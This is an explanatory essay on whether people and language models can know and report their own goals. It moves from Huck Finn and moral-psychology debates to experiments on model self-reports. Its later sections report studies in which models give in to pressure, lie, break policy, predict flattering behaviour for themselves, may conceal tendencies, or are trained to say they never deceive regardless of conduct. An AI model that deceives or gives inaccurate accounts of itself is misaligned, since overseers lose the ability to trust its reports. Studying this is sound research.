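| What he would pursue | To keep Jim free | Leaves out the aim he acted on |
| What drives his learning | Jim's safety, Jim's friendship or both | Impossible to judge from the story |
| What he wants to want | To hand Jim over | Correct |
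| Nothing | None, because he merely flinched | Made up afterwards |

Huck's next move makes the last verdict hard to believe. When the men want to look at the raft, he begs them to help him tow it ashore and lets them conclude that his family has smallpox. They leave in a hurry. Someone who had merely flinched would not have found such an effective way to keep them from Jim.

It is also hard to believe that Huck's actual goal was to hand Jim over. He never does it, and later in the novel he writes to Jim's owner to say where Jim is, then tears up the letter although he expects to go to hell for it. We could say that he *stands for* slavery's morality at that point, which is useful to know about someone, but we can't infer from it what he is trying to bring about. The best guide to that seems to be what he would pursue as his beliefs and circumstances changed. By this standard, Huck makes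 a familiar mistake about himself. He notices his reluctance but misreads it as cowardice because his upbringing gives him no other name for it.

Huck reckons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. If he is right, his own comfort gave him no reason to prefer one choice to the other. This counts against a sceptic who might say that Huck was only sparing himself the misery of betraying a friend, though Huck worked it out only after he had lied to the men.

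### Whatever is right, or these particular things

Huck wants to keep Jim free but doesn't know that this is right. In the opposite case, a person wants to do whatever is right without knowing what that is. The philosopher Michael Smith emphasized this difference in 1994.

"She wants to do what is right" has two possible meanings. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains them with an example from W. V. Quine. "I want a sloop" can mean that I want some sloop or other, or that I want a particular one. Similarly, a woman can want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call a *de dicto* desire. Or she can want to do particular things that are in fact right, such as telling her friend the truth, which is a *de re* desire.

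Michael Smith argued against externalists, who think that a moral judgement moves people only if they also have a separate desire. He pointed out that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives change too. For example, a good libertarian who comes to believe that he ought to vote for the social democrats will then want to vote for them. Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by a standing desire to do whatever is right. But then the good person would care about honesty, or about his own children, only because it is right to do so. Smith called this a fetish. He borrowed a case from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man needs to think "and it's permissible to save one's wife" before he acts, he has "one thought too many".

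Few of his critics think the general desire to do right is itself a fault. Lillehammer describes a woman who has temporarily stopped caring about her husband's feelings and is tempted to have an affair. Only her desire to do right stops her. He also describes a father who reports his son for murder, knowing that the son will be executed. It would be strange to demand that a good father want his son's death for any reason other than that reporting him is right.

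Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, argues that the two kinds of desire work together. If a devoted painter decides that morality requires him to give up painting, he will still love it for a while, and a wish to do right can move him to stop in the meantime. The same wish can lead someone to find out whether raising the minimum wage helps the poor before she has any view about it. Carbonell adds that Williams's husband may care enough about his wife to save her anyway and have the second thought because he is careful. Bosco compares such people to Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and follows her doctor's advice about what that is. Nobody would think worse of Haley for having no separate desire for a particular healthy food, such as oat bran.

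These replies show that a good person can have the general desire. Michael Smith's charge still has some force against someone who has no other moral desire. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir rejects his argument, but she too hesitates to hold up such a person as an ideal.

The distinction affects what the donor can truthfully say about her motives. If she wants only to do right, the patients' recovery matters to her only as an instance of something right, so she would be wrong to say she wants it for its own sake. Her feeling of rightness would be the same whether or not she also cared about the patients. But suppose a friend persuades her that charity is wrong. If she wanted only to do right, she should lose all interest in whether the patients get treatment. If she still finds herself hoping they get it, as Huck still wanted Jim to be free, she cares about them as well.

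### From how a goal began to what it is

Suppose that Ruth's parents praised her whenever she owned up to something, and that as an adult she values honesty. The praise may explain why she wants to be honest, but it doesn't show that she really wants approval, because what caused a desire need not be what the desire is for.

Schroeder's account of how people acquire new intrinsic desires shows why the step fails. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. The baby may come to want her presence as a means to these things. The same learning can also make it want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it understands the connection. A grown man who misses his mother doesn't really want a dry bottom, even if that desire helped make him want her presence. Svavarsdóttir makes a similar point about morality: a desire that a person first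 derives from her wish to be moral may later operate independently of that wish.

One desire can depend on another in two ways. Ruth's desire for honesty depends *rationally* on her desire for approval if she wants to be honest because she thinks it will win approval. It depends only *causally* if approval produced or sustains the desire but is not part of her reason for it. James Dreier uses this distinction in his reply to Michael Smith. He imagines a person who wants to be moved by whatever makes acts right, and this desire produces new ones, such as the desire to treat people fairly. Bosco explains that the new desires depend on the first one causally but not rationally, so the person wants fairness as an end in itself.

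Ruth's childhood is still relevant, because it makes approval a more likely candidate than, say, money. To show that approval is what she wants *now*, we would need to know what happens when she learns that honesty will no longer bring it:

| How Ruth responds to the news | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| She stops being honest at once | She wanted honesty as a means to approval |
| She becomes less honest over many occasions that bring no approval | Approval was sustaining her honesty |
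| She stays honest | She wants honesty for its own sake, or has a habit of it, or has some other reason |

If Ruth stays honest, we would want to rule out habit as the explanation. Someone with a habit of saying "that was my fault" will say it in the usual situations. If Ruth doesn't want people to have false beliefs because of her, she will also find ways to correct kinds of false impressions she has never dealt with before, for example by writing to a newspaper that praised her for a colleague's idea.

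Her letter would also be evidence against a wish for approval, since she gives up praise she could have kept. She might still be hoping for praise for her modesty, so the strongest evidence would come from cases where she expects the people she most admires to think she is a fool. It would also suggest that she wants honesty rather than approval if she later checks whether her confession was accurate, not how people received it.

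The middle row of the table is the difficult one, because the accounts of goals disagree about it even when we know everything Ruth did. On Pober's theory, her honesty may have been only a cue that predicted approval, in which case she wanted approval all along. On a dispositional view, she may have wanted honesty for its own sake for as long as she would have chosen it over approval, and then gradually stopped wanting it. If the donor found out that her own concern for the patients would fade in this way, she still wouldn't know whether to say she had cared about them for their own sake.

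## How can a report about one's own goals be checked?

On most accounts of what a goal is, the donor could be wrong when she says she wants the patients to recover for their own sake. Someone else could check by giving her a test that never mentions her goals, asking her friends, or watching what she does. She could also check by introspecting more carefully or asking herself what she would do if things were different.

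### Stories about strangers

In the picture-story test, a person makes up a story about each of roughly six pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to another man or one of two people on a park bench. Trained scorers then count how often the characters show certain motives. They score power when a character takes forceful action, seeks prestige or stirs up strong feelings in someone else, as when the captain shouts at the man so that the crew will respect him. They score affiliation when a character wants to start, keep or repair a friendly relationship, as when the captain apologises to an old friend. They score achievement when a character wants to do something better or is unhappy at having failed.

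Psychologists worked out what to count by arousing a motive in some people and seeing how their stories changed. Scoring is fairly consistent, with pairs of scorers working separately agreeing on 81% to 88% of the images in two studies reported in *Goal Imagery* (Schultheiss and Brunstein, 1999). Participants each wrote about 500 words containing around four images of power, and the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

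Researchers infer implicit motives from indirect tests, while self-attributed motives are those that people claim for themselves, usually on a questionnaire. In 1989, David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that these are different kinds of motive, not two measurements of the same one. In their view, implicit motives predict what people keep doing over the years because they enjoy it, and self-attributed motives predict how people respond when a situation makes clear what others expect. For example, a woman with a strong implicit achievement motive might keep setting herself harder problems at home. A man who merely thinks of himself as ambitious might volunteer for a difficult project when his manager asks, but never look for one.

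If they are right, the two kinds of score should hardly correlate. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples totalling 6,151 people and found a correlation of 0.13, which means that one score accounts for about 1.7% of the variation in the other. For power alone the correlation was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. People's personal goals don't seem to follow their implicit motives either. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* reports that the goals of 309 Americans and Germans correlated with the motives they claimed, but hardly at all with the motives in their stories.

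Schultheiss and colleagues (2008) describe research in which success or failure at a personal goal affected people's mood only to the extent that the goal matched an implicit motive. Someone could therefore achieve what she said she wanted and be surprised at how little she enjoyed it.

Critics have long doubted whether the test is reliable, because what a person writes about one picture says little about what she will write about the next. Its defenders reply that someone who has just written about a quarrel may want to write about something else. The dispute affects the meta-analysis, because an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. Researchers correct for this with a formula:

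corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire)

To correct for unreliability in the stories, Köllner and Schultheiss used the agreement between scorers, which averaged 0.86. But scorers can agree about a story even if its writer would produce a very different one next time. Before the correction, the correlation between the story and questionnaire scores was 0.095, and the questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.75. If the true reliability of the stories were only 0.3 (an invented figure), the corrected correlation would be about 0.20, or 4% of the variation. For the corrected correlation to reach 0.5, the stories' reliability would have to be about 0.05, and a test that unreliable would predict almost nothing. So unreliability could hide some agreement between the two kinds of score, but probably not much.

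People's reports may still be true. A man can sincerely value achievement without much enjoying difficult tasks. His questionnaire and his stories are then both accurate, and only the use of the word "achievement" for both is misleading. The stories come closer to revealing his *actual* goal if a goal is whatever rewards him than if it is a desire he endorses.

If the donor's stories were full of people seeking prestige, the admiration hypothesis would be more likely. But none of the three motives is a wish for strangers to be better off. Schultheiss and Brunstein point out that helping someone can satisfy the power motive, as a benign way of influencing people, and the affiliation motive, as a way of making friendly contact. So a story about a nurse who saves a patient would be hard to use as evidence of concern for patients.

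### What friends can see

A friend might notice that the donor brings up her giving at dinner, or that she asks after the clinic when there is nobody to impress. In *Who Knows What About a Person*, the psychologist Simine Vazire (2010) proposed a model of when other people know a person better than she knows herself. People should judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, while others should be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, those that are much better to have than to lack, such as intelligence.

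In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality. Some rated themselves too high and others too low, so they were not simply flattering themselves. People close to them often gave even higher ratings, but still rated the cleverer and better-looking people above the rest. Vazire concludes that, overall, people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

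Terminal goals are awkward for this model because they are both hard to observe and highly evaluative. The donor has a stake in thinking that she gives for the patients' sake, and her friend can't see whether she does. Similarly, a reply to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2010) notes that even friends find traits such as insecurity difficult to detect, and suggests that people very close to someone are probably the best judges. The donor would therefore do better to ask her husband than her colleagues. But he may be relying on the same general ideas about why people give to charity as she is, so his agreement adds little unless he can point to something he has seen her do. If he disagrees, he is more likely to have a particular reason.

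### Asking why, and picturing it

The donor could also try harder to introspect, for example by listing her reasons for giving. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that this can backfire. They asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who just tasted and rated. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups moved away from expert opinion. One explanation is that people find the reasons that are easy to put into words. A student might write that a jam is lumpy and then rate it lower, although lumps had never bothered her.

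However, expert opinion is an odd standard for judging someone's own taste. A student who disagrees with the experts may have found out what she really likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that attitudes people form after analysing their reasons could be better informed and less impulsive. Still, the students' stated preferences changed just because someone had asked them to explain those preferences, which is a problem for anyone using introspection to find out what she wanted all along. Wilson and colleagues add that such changes are most likely when people know little about what they are judging, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when a reason against it comes to mind. The donor has never visited the clinic, so at least the first condition applies to her.

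Picturing a goal may be a better way to check whether it suits one's motives than analysing it. Schultheiss and Brunstein suspected that implicit motives respond to experiences and images but not to verbal descriptions, so a person can accept a goal without noticing that nothing about it appeals to her. In their first study, they told 50 people that they would counsel a stranger about a personal problem, firmly interrupting and giving advice. They expected this to suit people with strong motives for both power and affiliation. Half listened to a twelve-minute recording that took them through the conversation in detail and asked at several points how they felt. In this group, people with both motives were the most committed to the task and the most aroused. Among those who heard no recording, having both motives made no such difference.

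The second study tested whether imagining a goal also affects what people do. The experimenters gave 52 male students the goal of beating an invented player who held first place on a Tetris high-score list. Some imagined knocking other players off the list to reach the top. The rest imagined the colours on the screen and the feel of the keyboard. Among those who had imagined winning, men with a stronger power motive got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.39, and were more likely to sign the list with their full name or surname. Among the others, the correlation between power motive and score was −0.25, which could easily be chance.

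These studies are small, and participants found out only whether a new goal chosen by the experimenters suited them. The studies did not test whether people were right about goals they already had. Schultheiss and Brunstein acknowledge that they did not compare imagining a goal with thinking about it equally carefully in words. The results still give some support to Krista Lawlor's method of picturing an outcome and noticing how one responds. To try it, the donor could follow the recordings and picture the scene in detail, for example one particular patient walking out of the clinic.

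### Three questions for the donor

The donor can also ask herself about three situations that she hasn't faced:

| Question | If she wants the recipients to be better off | If she wants the pleasure of giving | If she wants to be admirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she give if nobody could ever find out? | Yes | Yes, unless the pleasure needs an audience | Yes, perhaps even more gladly |
| Would she be just as happy if a stranger paid for the same treatment first? | Yes | No | No |
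| Would she stop if the charity proved useless? | Yes, and she would look for another way to help | Only if the news spoiled the pleasure | Yes, if she thinks it foolish to fund a useless charity |

The question about secrecy separates these hypotheses the least, though people often treat it as decisive. The donor can learn from it whether she wants actual praise, but a woman who wants to be admirable can give in secret and think better of herself for it.

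The question about the stranger is more informative, because only concern for the recipients would make a donor indifferent to who pays. The crowding-out experiments tested a version of it with real money. The donor has to imagine that the stranger pays for the same patients she meant to help and that nobody else needs her money. Otherwise, she would have good reason to give elsewhere under any of the hypotheses. Even if she felt disappointed, she might also care about the patients.

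When the charity proves useless, what she does next is more informative than whether she stops. If she wanted the recipients to be better off, she still has a reason to look for another charity. If she wanted the pleasure, the news has spoiled it, and she might wish she had never heard it. A woman who wants to be admirable would probably look for another charity too, so this question mainly tests the pleasure hypothesis. If she answers all three questions as a person concerned for the recipients would, her answer about the stranger is therefore the strongest evidence against the admiration hypothesis.

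But she has only imagined her answers, and she knows which ones sound best. She may predict her feelings by asking how a caring person would feel, which relies on the same opinion of herself that she was trying to check. The bystanders in Latané and Darley's research denied, even afterwards, that other people's presence had affected whether they helped, so they would presumably have predicted no effect beforehand.

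An observed choice avoids some of this, because she gives something up whichever option she takes. She could ask the clinic to stop sending letters, tell nobody that she still gives, and see whether she is still giving in two years. But she would know she was testing herself, so she might keep giving just to pass. An event she doesn't control would be a better test. Suppose she writes down today that she would be glad if the clinic no longer needed her, and next spring a foundation takes over its costs. If she is then annoyed, she has evidence against her report that she couldn't easily have arranged or explained away in advance.

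### Why behaviour doesn't settle it alone

It may seem that with enough choices like these, nobody would need the donor's own account at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is wrong. They describe an agent using two parts. The reward function *R* assigns a number to what the agent might do in each situation, according to how much she wants it. The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her good sense, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she does in every possible situation:

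*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only behaviour, so he has to work out both *p* and *R* from π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for *any* reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour he sees. The donor's case takes two lines:

wants the patients to recover + always picks the best way to get what she wants → gives

wants the patients to stay ill + always picks the worst way to get what she wants → gives

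Suppose a woman gives money to a clinic, apparently because she wants its patients to recover. A woman who wanted them to stay ill, but always chose the worst means to that end, would act the same way, because reversing both the goal and the planning cancels out. Watching the donor for longer doesn't help. If the clinic closed, either woman would look for another. Either would also give in secret and be glad when a stranger paid.

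We probably can't identify the sensible explanation by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it needs only two extra minus signs. An explanation on which she wants nothing and just does what she does is probably simpler than either, because a sensible explanation has to describe how people actually go wrong. A full one would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

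We rule out the idea that the donor secretly hates the sick by using what we already believe about people, such as that they don't reliably do the opposite of what would get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs like these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because we often agree about one another's motives and couldn't have reached that agreement from behaviour and simplicity alone. Some explanations can therefore still be more plausible than others, but their result shows that the plausibility has to come from something other than the behaviour.

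The assumptions also matter when both explanations are believable. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he had them. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. We could find out by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, if we assume that she acts sensibly on that knowledge. Looking inside her head could also help, but we would first have to know what the states we found there represented.

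The donor's unread annual reports raise the same problem. They suggest that she doesn't much care what the clinic achieves if we assume that she is well organised, but not if we assume that she puts off all her paperwork. She could tell us which is true, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating a person's view of her own rationality as final. People miss their own biases, and what they say about their values can change with the order of the questions. Her statement is also one more piece of behaviour, and with a sufficiently perverse planner she would say that she cares because she doesn't. To learn anything from what she says, we have to assume that people's statements about their goals usually have some connection with those goals.

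That seems a reasonable assumption, and interpreting her behaviour requires assumptions too. We can then use her statements and her behaviour to help interpret each other. If the donor says "I care what the clinic achieves, but I never get round to reading about it", her explanation for the unread reports predicts that she will listen if a friend starts telling her about the latest one. If she changes the subject, and does so again the next time, we have reason to doubt what she said.

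## Can language models report the goals that training gave them?

The donor's friends have no independent record of what she wants, so they have to assume that what she says has some connection with it. Experimenters studying language models can do without part of this assumption. A language model is a computer program that produces text. It gets its abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the output matches examples or earns a high score. Experimenters can train a preference into a model, check that the training worked by testing the model on thousands of choices, and then ask it what it prefers. They can also ask a copy that never had the training, and switch off parts of the model to see what changes.

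A self-report here is text in which a model describes its own preferences. It can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the model feels anything, and none of these experiments shows that any model feels anything.

### Macbeth's taste in condos

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the tastes of 100 fictitious shoppers. Each shopper chose between two products of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed in the same five attributes each time, which for condos included size and ceiling height. For each shopper, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and the shopper preferred the option with the higher weighted total.

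The weights work as they did in Morris and colleagues' study of rental homes, except that here they can be negative. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −80 (an invented figure), high ceilings count against a condo.

The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all, but never showed them the weights. Drawing the weights at random mattered because a model trained on a lot of writing about property can predict that people like space and high ceilings, but it can't predict from that writing that Macbeth hates high ceilings.

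Each model then made 50 new choices for each shopper, and the researchers worked backwards to the weights it was using. Their method, logistic regression, assumes that

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅))

where each *d* is how far A exceeds B on one attribute. It then finds the weights *w* that best fit the choices. These correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn, so the models had learned the shoppers' tastes well but not perfectly.

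Finally, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They used fresh conversations and told the model not to state a choice, so it could not infer the answer from choices it had just made. They compared its answers with the weights recovered from its own choices, because a model that has learned Macbeth's tastes imperfectly should report the tastes it acts on.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights used in choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
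|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the shoppers' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Shoppers absent from all the training, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Shoppers absent from all the training, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row compares the original models' answers with the weights that the *trained* models used. Those answers barely predicted those weights, so the trained models weren't relying on general knowledge about shoppers. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

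To train the models to report the weights, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, so the improvement did not come from memorised answers. The trained models came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing between homes.

The last two rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. They concern characters making choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and the models had to rely on what they already associated with each character. Common sense could have produced both the choices and the reports, and another model with the same common sense might have guessed the weights equally well. The report training may mainly have taught the models to express such opinions on a scale from −100 to 100.

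Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. They point out that training a model on Macbeth's choices might, as a side effect, dispose it to describe his tastes correctly. Similarly, a child can learn from her parents both to skip dessert and to say that sweet things don't agree with her. What she says may be true, even though she didn't learn it by examining her appetite.

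### Looking for the preference inside the model

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated whether accurate reports draw on whatever drives the model's choices. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both.

They repeated the shopper experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose weights are public, and trained the models only on choices. The largest model learned to choose according to the shoppers' tastes before it could report those tastes well. Early in training, its choices correlated with the tastes at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

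Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate. Two of them tended to report the shoppers' tastes backwards, and the researchers could not fully explain why. In another model family, Gemma 4, only the larger of two models ever gave accurate reports. Its choices and reports improved together, so the delay may be peculiar to Qwen3.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. When the researchers switched off the changes from training layer by layer, they found that the faithful version of the large Qwen3 model held the preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful version. They suggest that the parts of the model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. To support this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer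 model that had failed to report accurately. Its reports became much more accurate, while training only later layers did not help.

They then made 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model started from the faithful version and the other from the unfaithful one. Both learned the same new shopper's tastes from the same data, and they chose almost equally well. For every part of the newly trained material, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

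As a further check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover a given share of the training's effect. This is fairly good evidence that accurate reports in these models share a cause with the choices. Nisbett and Wilson's critics could not establish such a shared cause in people by comparing answers alone.

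The method works better for groups than for single models, because individual scores varied widely and overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a process unconnected with its choices.

Even if the model's choices and reports have the same cause, the reports may not show self-knowledge. The model chooses on behalf of Macbeth, so training may have stored something like the fact that Macbeth hates high ceilings. The model could use this fact both to choose for him and to describe him, as a personal shopper might use knowledge of a client's tastes. Its report would then be grounded, but it would be about Macbeth rather than the model itself. The donor wants to know what she herself wants, so an experiment closer to her case would give the model a preference that belonged to no character.

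### Would another model have given the same answer?

In an earlier experiment, described in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second model predicted them, and the researchers concluded that models have privileged access to some information about themselves.

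Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could succeed at this by working out the response it would give and checking that response for the answer. A person who is asked whether her reply to an invitation would begin with "yes" or "no" can do the same, without learning anything about why she would accept.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a model with privileged access should judge its own states more accurately than another model with the same outside information. They applied this standard to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature was high or low, and a second model judges the writer's temperature from the same prompt and sentence. If the writer does no better, it may only have noticed that the sentence was odd. Nisbett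 and Bellows used this observer test on people reading a job application.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied a similar test to much broader tendencies. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in to pressure, lying and breaking company policy. In one test, the model answers a question correctly and the user then insists that a different answer is right. They recorded how often the model gave in on each academic subject, and asked it to predict those rates. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrongly predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

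They tested nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. This table gives the average correlation between various predictions and a model's actual behavior.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI in general from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
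| The model, asked about AI in general and shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past rates, the models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, while a separate model that read the same record reached 0.28.

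The researchers also asked whose behaviour each model's answers fitted best:

self-advantage = fit to the model's own behaviour − average fit to other models' behaviour

Self-advantage is how much better a model's answers fit its own behaviour than other models' behaviour. It should be clearly positive if the model knows its own tendencies, and near zero if it is describing AI systems in general. When models had seen the exact questions, their answers scored 0.27 for fit with their own behaviour and 0.25 for fit with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02.

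This would tell us little if all models behaved alike, because one model's accurate account of itself would then fit the rest. In some respects they are alike. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that twenty leading models had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks when they had to carry out the tasks they chose. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was peculiar to the model:

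share peculiar to the model = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9 (invented figures), the share would be about 0.56. The actual estimates ranged from about 0.04 for knowledge of academic subjects, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for some tests of obeying company policy. So for some behaviours, a model could have reported a good deal about itself, but its answers mostly did not.

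Larger and more capable models were not clearly better. The researchers compared six small and medium-sized models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the four behaviours that allowed a fair comparison. The stronger models' unaided self-reports were more accurate by only 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so the data are also consistent with a modest improvement. Where the stronger models did predict better, they predicted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Their advantage therefore seems to come from a better understanding of how AI systems behave in general rather than from better knowledge of themselves.

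The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more favourable prediction. When models had only a description of a harmful behaviour, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. For academic knowledge, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating, but the pattern looks a lot like the flattering accounts that people give of their own motives.

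The models might have known their tendencies and concealed them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model reports only *how many* of the things on a list it would do, without revealing which ones. Predictions made this way were no better. This is some evidence against concealment, though Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully rule it out.

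Their results seem to conflict with the shopper experiments, but the tasks are quite different. A model choosing a condo for Macbeth has to use his weights to make the choice, so a report can draw on them. But it does not need to represent, in any one conversation, how often it gives in to pressure across dozens of them. Blandfort and Pawar offer roughly this explanation, though they did not test it directly. If they are right, there is less reason to trust the donor's claim about the patients, because it also concerns how she would choose across many situations.

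### Stated interests and chosen rooms

Researchers can also compare a model's stated interests with its behavior. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models hundreds of times what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often named AI and creativity. The researchers then built a virtual house with four rooms of letters for the model to read and answer. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

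The models' stated interests predicted which letters they chose in two cases out of three. Sonnet 4 took 55% of its letters from the room that matched its stated interests and Opus 4 took 42%, but Sonnet 3.7 took only 26%. Choosing at random would have given about 25%.

The researchers then introduced coins. In one version, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the room of criticism cost 2. Sonnet 4's share of favourite letters fell from 55% to 28%, and Opus 4's from 42% to 36%. In another version, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the room of criticism earned 20. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in its favourite room than in any other, but the other two models switched to reading criticism. Some models entered and left the highest-paying room without reading anything.

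This is hard to interpret because nobody had told the models what the coins were for. A model that collected them may give little weight to its stated interests, or it may have interpreted the task as collecting coins.

The models' answers to a questionnaire were less stable. Tagliabue and Dung adapted a psychological questionnaire with 42 statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose, scored from 42 to 294 in total. Opus 4 averaged about 178. When the researchers also told it to put its answers in a code block, the average rose to 204, although the statements were the same. This sensitivity to format makes it harder to trust the answers as self-reports.

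A model's stated preferences can match its choices even if the statements don't come from introspection. A model that tends to produce text about consciousness will probably name that topic when someone asks what it would like to discuss, and choose letters about it when it can. The tendency could cause both the answer and the choice without the model having any information about the tendency.

### Choices that no words explain

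Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked only at models' choices, not their self-reports. For each of seven models, they recorded the internal activity as the model processed passages describing pleasant or unpleasant states, and took the difference between the two patterns. Adding a multiple of this difference to a model's activity is called steering. Each model then wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and later chose which one to continue in.

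In the most careful version, the models wrote everything without steering. The researchers then had each model process that text again, steered it only during the passages about one place, and switched the steering off before the choice. Only the stored results of the model's earlier processing differed between conditions. The words were the same, so they could not explain a difference in the choice. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the place and negative steering made it less likely.

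When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, steering moved the model's own choice about as much. The steering seems to have marked the place as good or bad, rather than recording how the model's own visit went. Lauren Ashwell's account of human desire similarly locates the attraction in how the cake looks.

The researchers gave one model, OLMo 2, a tool that cleared the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in a random direction. In one transcript, the model's report contrasted with its choice. It wrote "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences" and cleared negative steering in the same turn. The experiment did not measure whether models' reports agree with their choices.

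The model's denial of experience doesn't strictly conflict with its use of the tool, which shows only that the model tends to remove a certain internal pattern. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies that pattern. But the denial wouldn't have helped anyone predict what the model would do with the tool.

### When training writes the self-description

OLMo 2 may have written that sentence because training taught it to. Developers train models on how to talk about themselves as well as how to behave. Tagliabue and Dung found that most of the models they considered for the questionnaire refused to answer up to 80–100% of the time, which they attribute to training against emotional or introspective claims. They argue that if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none. The same would apply to a model's complaints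 of suffering if developers rewarded those. A model can also pick up such phrases from text that other models wrote.

A developer can train a model's description of itself separately from its conduct, for example by rewarding it for writing "I never deceive users" without checking whether it deceives them. Parents also teach children what to say about themselves, but they can't adjust the description and the conduct separately with nearly as much precision. Steven Byrnes expected his secretly rewarded robot to learn to be noticed following rules, and a model rewarded only for its self-description has even less reason to follow them.

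The problem remains even when a model's reports match its behavior. Suppose a developer trains a model both to refuse requests for help with fraud and to say that it refuses them. Its report is true, and we could rely on it while the training holds. But if later training made the model more willing to help with fraud, it might still say that it refuses.

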